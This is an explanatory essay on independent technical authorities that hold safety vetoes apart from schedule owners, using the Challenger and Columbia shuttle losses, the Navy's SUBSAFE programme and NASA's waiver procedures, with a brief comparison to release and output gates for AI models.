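# Independent technical authority: keeping safety vetoes away from those who own the schedule

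## Why safety gates are waived and what an independent veto changes

An independent technical authority is a person or body outside a project's chain of command that owns its safety requirements and decides on exceptions to them. Organisations that run dangerous systems set points that work may not pass until someone has shown it to be safe, but the people who ask for exceptions are usually under pressure to deliver. If those people can also grant the exceptions, a requirement tends to hold only until it interferes with delivery. An independent authority is meant to address this problem. Most experience with such authorities comes from spaceflight, submarines and nuclear power, and companies that develop AI models now face a similar problem.

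### The Challenger launch decision

On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA and Morton Thiokol discussed by telephone whether the space shuttle Challenger should fly the next morning. Thiokol built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster segments against hot gas. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and on that flight gas had blown past a primary seal and left soot behind it. Thiokol's engineers feared that colder, stiffer rubber would seal too slowly. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

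The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) used testimony to reconstruct what happened next. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch and that NASA might not be able to meet it until April. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went through their evidence again and stopped when they saw they were persuading nobody. Boisjoly testified that Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol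 recommended launch. The next morning a joint in the right-hand booster failed, and all seven crew members died.

The officials who could have stopped the countdown did not know about the argument. A deputy at Marshall had suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, but Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided against it. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich late that night about the ships that would recover the boosters and did not mention the O-rings. He later defended this by saying that no launch criterion covered joint temperature, so nobody needed a waiver. The launch director told the Rogers Commission that he would not have launched if he had known about the argument.

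Mulloy had already issued waivers over a related fault. In the summer of 1985 Thiokol inspected a booster from an April flight and found that the primary O-ring in its nozzle joint had never sealed and that hot gas had begun to erode the backup. Mulloy placed a "launch constraint" on later flights, which at NASA meant a safety problem serious enough to justify not launching. He then waived it for every flight that followed, and nobody above him had to agree. The Rogers Commission counted six consecutive waivers before Challenger's last mission, and neither Aldrich nor the head of space flight at headquarters knew of the constraint or the waivers. The joint that failed on Challenger was not a nozzle joint but a field joint, where workers at the launch site connect two booster segments. Enforcing the constraint would still have grounded the shuttle while engineers worked on the seals.

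It is less certain why Thiokol's managers changed their minds. The Rogers Commission concluded that they did so at Marshall's urging and "to accommodate a major customer". Mason testified that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, and he and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the engineering. Both men had an interest in giving that account after the accident, but the Commission was also inferring a motive that no witness had admitted.

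### Gates, waivers and vetoes

A *safety gate* is a point that work may not pass until someone has shown that it meets stated safety requirements. One example was the shuttle's Flight Readiness Review, a series of reviews that ran from the contractors up to NASA headquarters. The *schedule owner* is the person or unit judged on delivering on time and within budget. A *waiver* is recorded permission to proceed even though the work does not meet a requirement.

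A *veto* is the power to stop a decision, not just to advise against it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for delay after the teleconference and learned that NASA's managers would pass on his concerns "in advisory capacity". Thiokol had something close to a veto, since Hardy would not go against the company, but its managers gave up that power within an hour to the customer who wanted the launch. A *technical authority* is a person or body outside the project's chain of command that owns the technical requirements and decides on waivers to them.

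Complex machines rarely meet every requirement, so abolishing waivers is impractical. NASA required a waiver for any shuttle component whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle, and the booster field joint was one of many such components. Organizations therefore need to decide who can grant waivers and on what evidence.

AI developers have two kinds of gate to consider. A *release gate* governs whether a model may be trained further, used inside the company or released. After a model passes that gate, an *output gate* automatically checks the AI system's individual outputs and lets each take effect only if it meets a *specification*, a written, checkable statement of what the gate must allow and block.

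A checker in that position is often called a gatekeeper. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts a rigorous one would need. A world model predicts what would happen if an output took effect. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable; for an AI that designs medicines, it might limit how harmful a proposed molecule could be. A verifier then tries to prove that the output meets the specification, or at least to put an upper bound on the probability that it does not. The AI itself can remain a black box because the guarantee applies to its output. However, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps supports only about 37% confidence that the specification will hold in reality. People still have to choose the specification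 and decide how much remaining risk to accept, and a gate that blocks useful work gives somebody a reason to loosen or bypass it.

### The incentive to waive

A simple model shows why it matters who decides. Suppose that a delay costs the organisation D, that an accident costs it L, and that going ahead without meeting the requirement carries a probability p of the accident. The decider personally bears a share b of the delay cost and a share a of the accident loss. Waiting costs the decider bD, and going ahead carries an expected cost of paL. A self-interested decider therefore waives the requirement when

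p < bD / (aL)

Suppose a delay costs $10 million and an accident costs $5 billion. The organisation bears both costs in full, so it should waive a safety gate only when the risk of an accident is below 10/5,000, or 0.2%. A manager who is held responsible for the whole delay but would bear only 5% of the accident's cost has a threshold of 10/250, or 4%, which is twenty times as high.

| Who decides | Share of delay cost (b) | Share of accident loss (a) | Waives when p is below |
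|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation as a whole | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |
| A manager judged on schedule | 100% | 5% | 4% |
| A manager who bears 5% of each | 5% | 5% | 0.2% |
| A reviewer who bears no delay cost | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The manager's decision harms the organisation when the risk is between 0.2% and 4%. At a risk of 1%, the organisation faces an expected loss of $50 million to save $10 million, so it should wait. The manager weighs only $2.5 million against the same $10 million and goes ahead. A manager need not be unusually reckless to do this. No one could lose $5 billion in salary or reputation, so a is small for almost any individual, while a missed date is certain and is attributed to a particular person.

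Managers discover their mistakes only slowly through experience. If each flight carried a 4% risk of failure, six flights would all succeed about 78% of the time, and the people who had approved them could cite six successes. Richard Feynman, a physicist who sat on the Rogers Commission, compared NASA's reasoning about O-ring damage to Russian roulette because NASA treated each safe return as a reason to accept the same damage, or more, on the next flight.

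Giving the decision to someone with no stake in the schedule can replace one bias with another. A reviewer who bears some of the accident loss but none of the delay cost (b = 0) has a risk threshold of zero and will block anything that carries any risk. At a risk of 0.01%, such a reviewer would impose a $10 million delay to avoid an expected loss of $500,000. A reviewer who blocks everything also gives managers a respectable argument for going over the reviewer's head.

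The threshold for waiving a gate depends on the ratio between a person's share of the delay and their share of the accident. Someone who bears 5% of each has the same 0.2% threshold as the whole organisation. An organisation could try to correct the ratio by making the schedule owner answer for more of the accident, or the technical authority answer for some of the delay. It could also bring both shares close to zero, in which case the formula gives no answer and the decision rests on professional judgment. This last option is probably closest to what most designers of technical authorities have in mind, and it depends heavily on that judgment being good.

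The formula also treats p as known, but p was in dispute before the Challenger launch. Boisjoly said that he could not put a number on his concern. The Rogers Commission found that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers appeared to believe that the O-ring risk was critical. Mulloy had test results showing that a seal held with 0.125 inches cut out of the ring, while the worst erosion seen on a field joint in flight was 0.053 inches. The managers may therefore have thought the risk was tiny, in which case different shares of the cost would not have changed their answer. Pressure can also affect the estimate, because someone who wants a low number will look less hard for reasons to doubt it.

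When the risk estimate is uncertain, the decision can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence places the risk somewhere between 0.1% and 5%. If the project must show that the risk is below 0.2%, it cannot, and the launch waits. If the objectors must instead show that the risk is above 0.2%, the launch proceeds on the same evidence because they cannot do so either. Lund testified that Thiokol was used to defending its readiness to fly, but that this time "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which the engineers could not do. An independent veto holder can refuse to let the burden of proof shift to the objectors, and that may matter as much as any correction to the incentives.

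### The commitment problem

An organisation can want exceptions that it will later regret even when the person deciding is unbiased. "Rules Rather than Discretion", a 1977 paper on economic policy by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives the standard account of this problem. The best plan to announce in advance may no longer be the best one to follow when the time comes, and people who foresee this will not believe the announcement.

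A safety gate has this property because much of the benefit of a strict rule comes from what the project team does before the deadline. Suppose a faulty seal carries a 0.1% risk per flight, and the project could repair it in advance for $20 million. With the costs used above, each flight with the faulty seal has an expected loss of $5 million, while holding the flight costs $10 million, so on every launch day the waiver is the right choice for the organisation as a whole. Over ten flights, however, the waivers add up to an expected loss of about $50 million. The team puts off the repair because it expects the waiver. Had it believed that no waiver would come, it would have paid for the repair at the start, and the organisation would have been about $30 million better off.

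The O-ring repair went much the same way. Thiokol set up a task force in August 1985, and by October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, was complaining that it was "constantly being delayed by every possible means". The shuttle kept flying because managers waived the launch constraint each time it came up. The wording had always allowed this, since a problem counted as a constraint only until someone resolved it or supplied "sufficient rationale" for believing it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy thought "constraint" meant he had to address the data at the readiness review, while Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, thought it meant nobody could launch until everyone agreed the problem was under control.

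In December, Russell wrote a memorandum recommending that the erosion problem be closed before the repair was finished. When the Rogers Commission asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, staff at Marshall marked the problem as closed in the tracking system. Mulloy called the entry an error, but because of it Challenger flew with no record of an open constraint.

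An independent veto makes the strict rule more believable, because the person under deadline pressure no longer controls the exceptions. However, some justified exceptions will also be refused. The commitment to the rule is also incomplete, because the schedule owner and the technical authority normally have a *common superior*, the lowest manager to whom both report, who will feel the deadline too.

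### Four kinds of independence

"Independent" can describe several different things about a safety office, and NASA's offices lacked more than one of them in 1986.

The reporting line determines who can give safety staff orders. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At Kennedy Space Center, most of the safety offices reported to supervisors responsible for preparing the shuttle for flight. The Rogers Commission criticised both arrangements for placing safety staff under the people whose work they were supposed to check. It also noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference before the Challenger launch.

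A safety office that reports outside a project may still depend on that project for money. After the Challenger accident, NASA created a new safety office at headquarters, but in 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. A project that funds its own safety office can cut the number of inspectors or analyses without overruling a finding. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, NASA never centralised the funding and the problem persisted.

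Independent access to information is easier to overlook than a separate budget or a separate superior, but a checker who has both can still miss important problems if the project chooses which ones to report. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring project offices to report flight safety problems and trends to the shuttle programme's managers. None of Marshall's monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985 went to those managers. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had suffered heat damage or gas leakage at the seals, against three incidents in twenty flights at 66°F or above. On the night of the teleconference the managers compared only the flights that had shown damage, which hid the effect of temperature. An independent analyst with the full record could have plotted all the flights in an afternoon.

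Career independence concerns who decides the checker's promotion, next posting and dismissal. A safety engineer who expects to return to the project after a two-year assignment has a reason to be agreeable, even if the project has no formal authority over the engineer during that assignment. The Challenger case offers little evidence about this. The Commission's finding about pressure concerned Thiokol's relationship with its customer, and the Commission did not find that Lund feared for his job.

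A body can be largely independent and still lack the power to stop anything. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, and allowed no more than four of its nine members to come from NASA, but the panel could only review and advise. It had followed the shuttle since 1971, and the Rogers Commission found no sign that it had ever examined the booster joint in detail. In 2002 a task force on the shuttle's contracts reported that NASA still had no truly independent safety function with authority to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed that certifying flight readiness require three "keys", held by NASA, the operating contractor and an independent safety function, so that any one of them could prevent a launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the third key an imperfect solution, but agreed that an independent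 safety function should have the power to shut down flight preparations.

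## Who owns the safety requirement: NASA after Columbia and the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme

Columbia, the second space shuttle NASA lost, broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the external fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch, sixteen days earlier, and hit the orbiter's left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry. The shuttle's specification required a design that would not shed debris dangerous to the crew or the vehicle, but foam had struck orbiters for 22 years, and managers had come to regard the damage as a maintenance issue. The investigators asked who should own such a requirement, and they drew much of their answer from the US Navy's submarine programmes.

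### A programme that waived its own requirements

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that one organisation, the Space Shuttle Program, held all authority over schedule, cost, the list of missions, safety, technical requirements and waivers to them. The organisation that owned the schedule could therefore set a requirement, decide whether a problem breached it, and grant a waiver if it did.

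The programme's response to the foam followed this pattern. In October 2002, during flight STS-112, foam came off the area where struts join the orbiter's nose to the tank and struck a booster. At the readiness review for the next flight, managers restated earlier assessments of foam loss, nobody challenged the weak argument for launching, and the flight went ahead. Nobody discussed the incident at the readiness review for Columbia's last flight. After foam hit Columbia, the chair of the mission management team looked up the reasoning that had justified flying after STS-112 and called it "lousy" in an e-mail.

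While Columbia was in orbit, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team asked for pictures of the wing. Programme managers refused, so the team had to prove that the damage was dangerous without images that could have shown it. The burden of proof had been reversed in the same way on the night before Challenger's launch, when Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe.

The Shuttle programme's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill its crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 (77%) of them. It granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a component, so the total does not prove that the individual decisions were bad. However, more than 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed for ten years, so they still relied on what engineers believed when they wrote them.

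NASA officials told the Board that any employee could halt an operation at the slightest sign of a problem. But the safety staff who attended the meetings about Columbia's wing said very little, partly because they still depended on the programme for funding. The programme manager, who was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, had only one person on safety staff.

The headquarters safety office had to sign the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, so it could in principle block a launch. But it relied on a safety review led by the head of the shuttle safety division at Johnson Space Center in Houston. This official held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and in one of them advised the programme on safety, so the review required the official to give an independent opinion of their own work. Headquarters had little analysis of its own to justify withholding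 its signature, and the Board noted that in committee the other side almost always had more information and more people able to analyse it.

### The two recommendations

In recommendation R7.5-1, the Board told NASA to establish an independent Technical Engineering Authority responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. It listed eight minimum duties, each related to a weakness the investigation had found.

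| Duty of the proposed authority | Related weakness in the shuttle programme |
|---|---|
| Develop and maintain technical standards for all shuttle projects | The programme set the requirements it had to meet |
| Be the only body that can waive a technical standard | The programme granted its own waivers |
| Analyse trends and risks, from subsystems up to the whole enterprise | The problem database held only those foam strikes that managers had declared to be anomalies, which hid the trend |
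| Own the systems for analysing failures and reporting hazards | Many hazard reports rested on subjective judgments and on the success of earlier flights |
| Analyse hazards across the whole shuttle | From 2001 the programme no longer required its contractor Boeing to do so |
| Decide what is and is not an anomaly | Some losses of foam never received that label |
| Verify launch readiness independently | An adviser to the programme led the safety review before launch |
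| Approve the terms for recertifying the shuttle | NASA had rejected or deferred nearly all the safety upgrades it proposed in 2000 |

Whoever defines an anomaly also influences which problems are considered for a waiver, because nobody asks for a waiver for a problem that the organisation has classified as normal. If the programme had kept the power to define anomalies, it could have avoided the new authority by classifying problems as normal and never sending it a case.

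The Board wanted the authority to be funded directly by headquarters and to have no connection to schedule or cost. Programme managers would keep control of those, and the two sides would have equal voices. They would not be equal on every question, though, because if only the authority can waive a standard, a programme manager who fails to persuade it has to comply, redesign the part or not fly.

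Recommendation R7.5-2 called for the headquarters safety office to have resources independent of the programme and direct authority over everyone in the shuttle's safety organisation. Under the two recommendations together, the schedule owner would no longer control the safety requirements or the people who checked compliance with them. The Board did not require NASA to complete either change before it resumed flights, only to produce a detailed plan by then and report annually to Congress afterwards.

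### How the Navy divides authority over submarines

The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving test off New England on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Investigators thought that a pipe carrying seawater had probably burst in the engine room, that the flooding had shut down the reactor, and that the crew could not then blow enough water out of the ballast tanks to surface.

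Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who was responsible for ship design and engineering at the Naval Sea Systems Command, told Congress in October 2003 that Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full pressure at depth. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. They found that 14% were below standard. If the rest were similar, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints. The shipyard had found clear evidence of a dangerous fault, but its schedule limited the investigation.

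Two months after the sinking, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding and help a submarine recover from it. SUBSAFE applies inside a *certification boundary*, which covers the structures, systems and components, such as the hull, the seawater pipes and the system for blowing the ballast tanks, that keep water out or bring the submarine back to the surface. For everything inside the boundary, the Navy requires records showing that the design, material, fabrication and testing met the requirements. It cannot certify a part whose records are missing, even if the part is probably sound. SUBSAFE does not cover other dangers, such as fires and collisions, unless they affect flooding or recovery.

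Under SUBSAFE, three parties share the decisions. The programme manager controls the money and the schedule. A technical authority sets the requirements and decides which technical options are acceptable, and the programme manager may choose only among those. A separate safety and quality assurance organisation verifies that the submarine complies. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a programme manager who wants to adapt a requirement needs approval from both the technical authority and the organisation that verifies compliance. At NASA, the shuttle programme could adapt a requirement by itself.

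The Navy could also withhold certification without losing the use of a ship. After Thresher, it limited each submarine's depth and manoeuvres until that submarine had been independently recertified, but still let it go to sea. NASA had no comparable middle course for a shuttle launch. It could only launch or wait, and a refusal is harder to sustain when it stops the flight altogether.

The Board drew on a second Navy organisation, Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the reactors on nuclear-powered ships. Its technical authority is itself responsible for safety and does not leave it to a separate oversight office. Directors serve for at least eight years, long enough to outlast many of the deadlines and managers that might put pressure on them. The organisation also records the reason for every technical requirement, so an engineer asked years later to relax a requirement can find out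 what it was for. When nobody dissents, managers are expected to examine the decision critically themselves.

### What the Navy's record can prove

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. It has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine at sea. The only submarine it has lost at sea since 1963 is USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board. The Navy had postponed the work needed to certify Scorpion, and experts still disagree about why it sank.

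The old rate, which would imply about 21 submarine losses between 1963 and 2026, is a poor guide because it includes the primitive boats of the 1910s and 1920s. From the end of the Second World War until 1963, the Navy lost three submarines at sea, or one every six years. Only Thresher sank from the kind of failure SUBSAFE was designed to prevent. Cochino sank after battery explosions and fires, and Stickleback after a collision. Even at one loss every six years, the Navy would have lost about ten submarines since 1963, so the improvement is probably real.

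The cause of SUBSAFE's safety record is harder to establish. After Thresher sank, the Navy replaved many brazed joints with welded ones and improved the system for blowing the ballast tanks. It later retired its diesel submarines, and the fleet shrank. All this happened alongside the change in who could approve exceptions. In January 2005 USS San Francisco ran into an undersea mountain at high speed, and one sailor died, but the submarine surfaced and got back to port. The collision severely tested the hull and the ballast system, but it doesn't show whether they would have been as strong if the programme manager had owned the requirements.

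The Board's other comparisons have similar limits. Naval Reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. This is good evidence that accidents are rare, although a true rate of one in 1,800 reactor-years would still produce such a record about 5% of the time. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently verifies launches for the US Air Force, reported a failure rate of 2.9% for the rockets it checked, against 14.6% for commercial launches. The Board credited the company's involvement with reducing engineering errors, but the two groups of launches also differed in customers, budgets and rockets.

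SUBSAFE had another advantage that NASA could not gain by reorganising. The Board described SUBSAFE's requirements as clear and achievable, with few waivers. They also covered a limited set of dangers on a fleet of broadly similar ships. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle with thousands of critical parts that NASA could not redesign or replace. A new owner of the shuttle's requirements would have taken on the same 3,233 waivers and would probably have had to renew most of them, though it might have examined them more often.

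### Warrant holders and trusted agents

NASA's first attempt to follow the Board's advice was the Independent Technical Authority, which it set up in 2004 and 2005. NASA's administrator gave authority over technical requirements to the chief engineer at headquarters, who then issued warrants to named senior engineers, known as *technical warrant holders*. Each warrant covered either a system, such as the shuttle, or a discipline, such as structures. A project that wanted to depart from a requirement needed the agreement of the relevant warrant holder, who was personally accountable for the decision.

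The few dozen warrant holders could not follow every project closely, so they relied on *trusted agents*, engineers at the field centres who did analysis, attended meetings and reported back to them. The arrangement followed the Board's design closely in that authority ran to headquarters and bypassed the programme. The trusted agents were its weak point, because an agent could also have a job on the project and would then be reporting on colleagues, and perhaps on a manager whose good opinion mattered. MIT researchers who simulated how the authority's influence might change over time treated such conflicts as one of its risks.

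Michael Griffin became NASA administrator in April 2005 and soon began to replace the warrant system with one that worked through the field centres. The warrant system did not last long enough to leave much evidence of how well it worked. No spacecraft went from design to flight under it, and no warrant holder had to sustain a refusal through years of budget cuts and missed dates.

### Programmatic and institutional authority

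The replacement took effect in 2007 with NPR 7120.5D, NASA's directive on managing spaceflight projects. It distinguishes two kinds of authority. *Programmatic authority* is the power to run a programme and deliver its results. As NASA (2013) explained in its magazine *ASK*, this power belongs to the associate administrator (the agency's most senior civil servant), the heads of the mission directorates, and the programme and project managers. *Institutional authority* belongs to the parts of NASA that serve all its programmes, including the field centres and the engineering, safety and health offices. The technical authorities are on the institutional side.

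NASA now has three technical authorities. The chief engineer is responsible for engineering, the chief of safety and mission assurance for safety, and the chief health and medical officer for the health of crews and other staff. According to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*, authority passes from the administrator to the associate administrator, who delegates it to these three officials. For engineering and safety, it then passes to the directors of the field centres and to selected people below them. These people approve changes and waivers to the requirements they are responsible for.

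NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, a briefing on the 2007 directive, lists two conditions for holding technical authority. The holder needs a formal delegation that traces back to the administrator, and funding independent of the programme or project. The funding condition matters because NASA's projects borrow many of their engineers from the field centres and pay for their time. An engineer paid by a project may give excellent advice but cannot act as a technical authority.

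This funding rule would have disqualified some of the safety staff NASA relied on before Columbia, but it protects less reliably against dual roles. It does not exclude a senior manager who is paid by headquarters but is also responsible for delivering a programme on time. Protection against dual roles therefore depends on whom NASA appoints and what other work they have.

NASA presented the new system as carrying out R7.5-1. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* also pointed out that the system applied to every spaceflight programme, whereas the Board had written only about the shuttle. This was a clear gain, because an authority tied to the shuttle would have had nothing to oversee after the shuttle retired in 2011. The field centres also employ most of NASA's specialists, so an authority based there can commission its own calculations, while the warrant holders had depended on borrowed help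 for the same work.

The Board had wanted one body to hold all eight duties and to be the only source of waivers to any technical standard, but NASA gave up that single owner. Under the 2007 system, three authorities each control their own requirements, and most of the authority reaches projects through centre directors. These directors do not own any project's schedule, but their centres need work from NASA's programmes to keep staff employed, so they have reasons to stay on good terms with the people who own the schedules.

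NASA also left the programme or project manager ultimately responsible for safety. There is a reasonable case for this, although it can look like a retreat from the Board's position. A manager who no longer answers for safety may treat it as the technical authority's problem and do only what that authority demands. But a manager who answers for safety, cost and schedule together has to trade them off, which is what the Board wanted to prevent. As a compromise, NASA kept the manager responsible for safety but removed the manager's power to grant some of the waivers.

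The health authority is the closest of the three to the Board's design. Under a directive that NASA (2025) issued in August 2025, its authority bypasses the centre directors. It runs from the chief health and medical officer to chief medical officers at the centres, all of them physicians, and at Johnson it continues to officials assigned to individual programmes. A centre director still appoints the centre's chief medical officer, but the head of the health authority must agree. The programme officials can settle a matter themselves only if they judge that it does not increase risk, and matters that do increase risk go to someone further from the project.

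The same directive gives the health authority a more conciliatory purpose than the Board had in mind. The authority's tasks include "identifying acceptable compromise through collaboration instead of simply monitoring compliance". An authority that helps design a solution hears about problems early, when they are cheap to fix, but it may also find it harder to reject a design it helped produce.

### The 2018 review

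In February 2017, as part of a wider assessment of its business services, NASA began an internal review of whether its technical authorities still met the intent of the Columbia report. Two of NASA's senior councils met jointly in April 2018 to consider the results, and NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records their decisions.

The review team had recommended narrowing the scope of formal technical authority, but NASA dropped this proposal after evaluating comments from the three authorities, the field centres, the mission directorates and other offices. The Mission Support Council decided to keep the existing structure and its independent funding. It also asked for a clearer description of each authority's role, including the part the director of Johnson Space Center plays in accepting risks to crews, and for staff to learn how to escalate disagreements.

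The structure survived a proposal to shrink it, so it evidently has support inside NASA. The review is weaker evidence that the structure works, because NASA was judging its own arrangements with advice from offices that had an interest in the answer. The recorded decisions concern roles, money and training, and include no comparison of accidents or waivers before and after 2007.

The council also told the chief financial officer to identify the "common and minimum core" of independently funded staff, along with any gaps and potential excess. By September 2018, according to NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018), the health authority's funding was at risk, and the chief engineer had until February 2019 to produce a plan to address this. Requiring a technical authority's funding to come from outside the project does not guarantee that it will be sufficient.

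### The associate administrator becomes chief engineer

The authority's powers come from NASA's own directives, which an administrator can rewrite, as Griffin did, and which expire unless the agency renews them. The agency issued an interim version of its spaceflight management rules in December 2024. In late April 2026, NASA still listed that version as extended only to 31 January 2026, pending a new edition. The health directive was due to expire on 13 August 2026. Late renewals are common in large bureaucracies and do not mean that the authorities stopped work.

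A larger change came in May 2026, when administrator Jared Isaacman reorganised the agency to speed up its missions, including a return to the Moon and a base there. In *NASA Announces Realignment to Accelerate Mission Delivery*, NASA (2026) said that the associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, would also serve as chief engineer. Field centre directors would continue to report to him, while the mission directorates, which run the programmes, would report directly to Isaacman.

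This arguably strengthens the engineering authority. Under an earlier directive from NASA (2023), the associate administrator oversaw the mission directorates, the field centres, the safety office and the chief engineer, so he supervised both the people who owned the schedules and the people who checked them. The directorates no longer report to him, so a dispute between a directorate and the chief engineer has to go to the administrator. The chief engineer also has a higher rank than before. NASA said the change would ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions".

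One objection to this arrangement is that the associate administrator has traditionally held programmatic authority, including the power to decide whether the largest projects may move to their next phase. If Kshatriya keeps that power, he will both approve a project's progress and own the engineering requirements it has to meet. NASA did not say in its announcement whether he will keep it. The agency's rule on independent funding would not prevent the overlap, since no project pays his salary. Isaacman, the new common superior, is also pressing for speed. He told staff that the directorates would report to him so that they could carry out the mission "as urgently and efficiently as possible", according to The Spokesman-Review's *NASA reorganization shuffle combines programs, lands KSC new director*.

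The deputy chief engineer exercises the engineering authority together with the chief engineer, according to NASA's *Katherine Van Hooser*, a profile of the official appointed in 2023. The deputy may now do much of the authority's daily work. In October 2026, following a retirement, NASA (2026) named the Artemis II astronaut Christina Koch as acting deputy from 1 November.

The safety authority still has its own chief. Nathan Vassberg received the post in August 2026 after holding it temporarily since December 2025, according to a staff memo published in NASA Watch's *Nathan Vassberg* (2026). He previously led safety work for the Moon to Mars programme, so he knows the projects he will have to judge. Kshatriya, who announced the appointment, ran that programme's office before becoming associate administrator.

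On paper, engineering and safety remain separate checks on a project. But both receive their authority through the associate administrator, who is now also the chief engineer. An engineer who appeals the chief engineer's decision to the associate administrator will therefore be appealing to the same person.

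## How waivers and disagreements are decided

At NASA, the basic rule is that whoever set a requirement, such as a technical authority, decides whether to waive it when a project says it cannot comply. The rule appears in training material NASA wrote in 2007, when its present system took effect. Anyone who thinks a decision is wrong can use a separate procedure to take it to a higher manager and, if necessary, to the head of the agency.

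### A tank below the agency's minimum

NASA's *Waivers Process* (2007), a set of training slides, uses the example of a pressure vessel, a tank that holds gas or liquid under pressure. The tank's *safety factor* is the load that would break it divided by the greatest load expected in service. NASA requires a factor of at least N, say 1.5. A project chooses a tank wrapped in composite fibre and, because it considers the technology risky, sets itself a stricter factor of N + m, say 1.75.

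The project later switches to a metal tank. It can lower the factor from 1.75 to 1.5 on its own, because it added the extra 0.25 itself, and only has to notify the next level of management. Going down to 1.4 would put the tank below the agency's minimum, so the project would need a waiver from the technical authority. This second reduction needs outside approval even though it gives up less strength than the first.

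According to NASA's *Waiver FAQ's*, a project submits its waiver request to the lead technical authority at its own level, which for an engineering requirement is the project's chief engineer. The request should identify the requirement, its source and, if known, its purpose. It should explain why the project cannot or should not comply, and give the technical case for the alternative. It should also assess the remaining risk, include a plan to reduce it, and name the level of management that will accept it.

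The project's chief engineer receives the request but often cannot grant it. The organisations that agreed to a requirement must also agree to waive it, unless they have formally delegated that power. The minimum safety factor is an agency requirement, so the decision is made by headquarters or a body it has chosen, such as the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, set up after the Columbia accident to carry out independent analysis. NASA reasons that the organisation that wrote a requirement best understands its purpose, and that waiver requests help that organisation see whether the requirement still makes sense.

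Before replying, the chief engineer must get the agreement of any other technical authority with a say in the matter and settle differences among them. The project then gets one binding answer and cannot pick the most favourable of several. After a refusal, the project can accept it, withdraw the request or appeal to a higher level. If it accepts or withdraws, the tank must still meet 1.5, so the project has to redesign it or buy a stronger one. An appeal keeps the weaker tank under consideration and takes the dispute to more senior people on both sides.

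### Approving a waiver and accepting its risk

A waiver that the technical authority has approved still needs the signature of a manager on the project's side, who accepts the remaining risk and authorises the project to proceed. NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010), the agency's standard for waiving safety requirements, requires this manager to be senior to the requester, in the requester's own reporting chain, and at or above the level of the technical authority who approved the waiver. By signing, the technical authority confirms that the request is in NASA's interests, that someone has quantified the risk and that the right experts have reviewed it, but does not accept the risk or authorise anyone to proceed.

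Either side can therefore stop a waiver, and the people who run the project remain responsible for the consequences. However, the manager who accepts the risk probably wants the same delivery date as the requester, so most of the independent protection comes from requiring the technical authority's signature.

The standard describes a nineteen-step process that begins when a worker finds that a job cannot meet a requirement and ends when a headquarters office files the result. NASA's field centres can decide many requests themselves. The chief of safety and mission assurance keeps authority over others, including any departure from the rules for spacecraft that carry people or for launching radioactive material. A formal dissent against a decision made at a centre or by a programme ends the delegated authority over that request and requires the chief to decide it, so an objector can move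 the decision further from the project.

Under the standard, if the chief of safety refuses a manager's request, the manager can appeal to NASA's associate administrator, who is now also the chief engineer.

The standard also provides a shortcut for urgent work. When a problem needs prompt correction, the senior safety official and the senior manager at the site can approve a waiver for the immediate operation and for a specified period. If they are elsewhere and time is short, they can agree by telephone and sign later. The officials who normally handle such requests review the waiver afterwards. Without a provision like this, staff would probably depart from requirements in emergencies and leave no record. But the standard also allows the shortcut when work is needed promptly "to avoid real-time operational constraints". A manager could argue that this covers a closing launch window, and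 a review after the launch would come too late to prevent it.

### Higher risks need higher signatures

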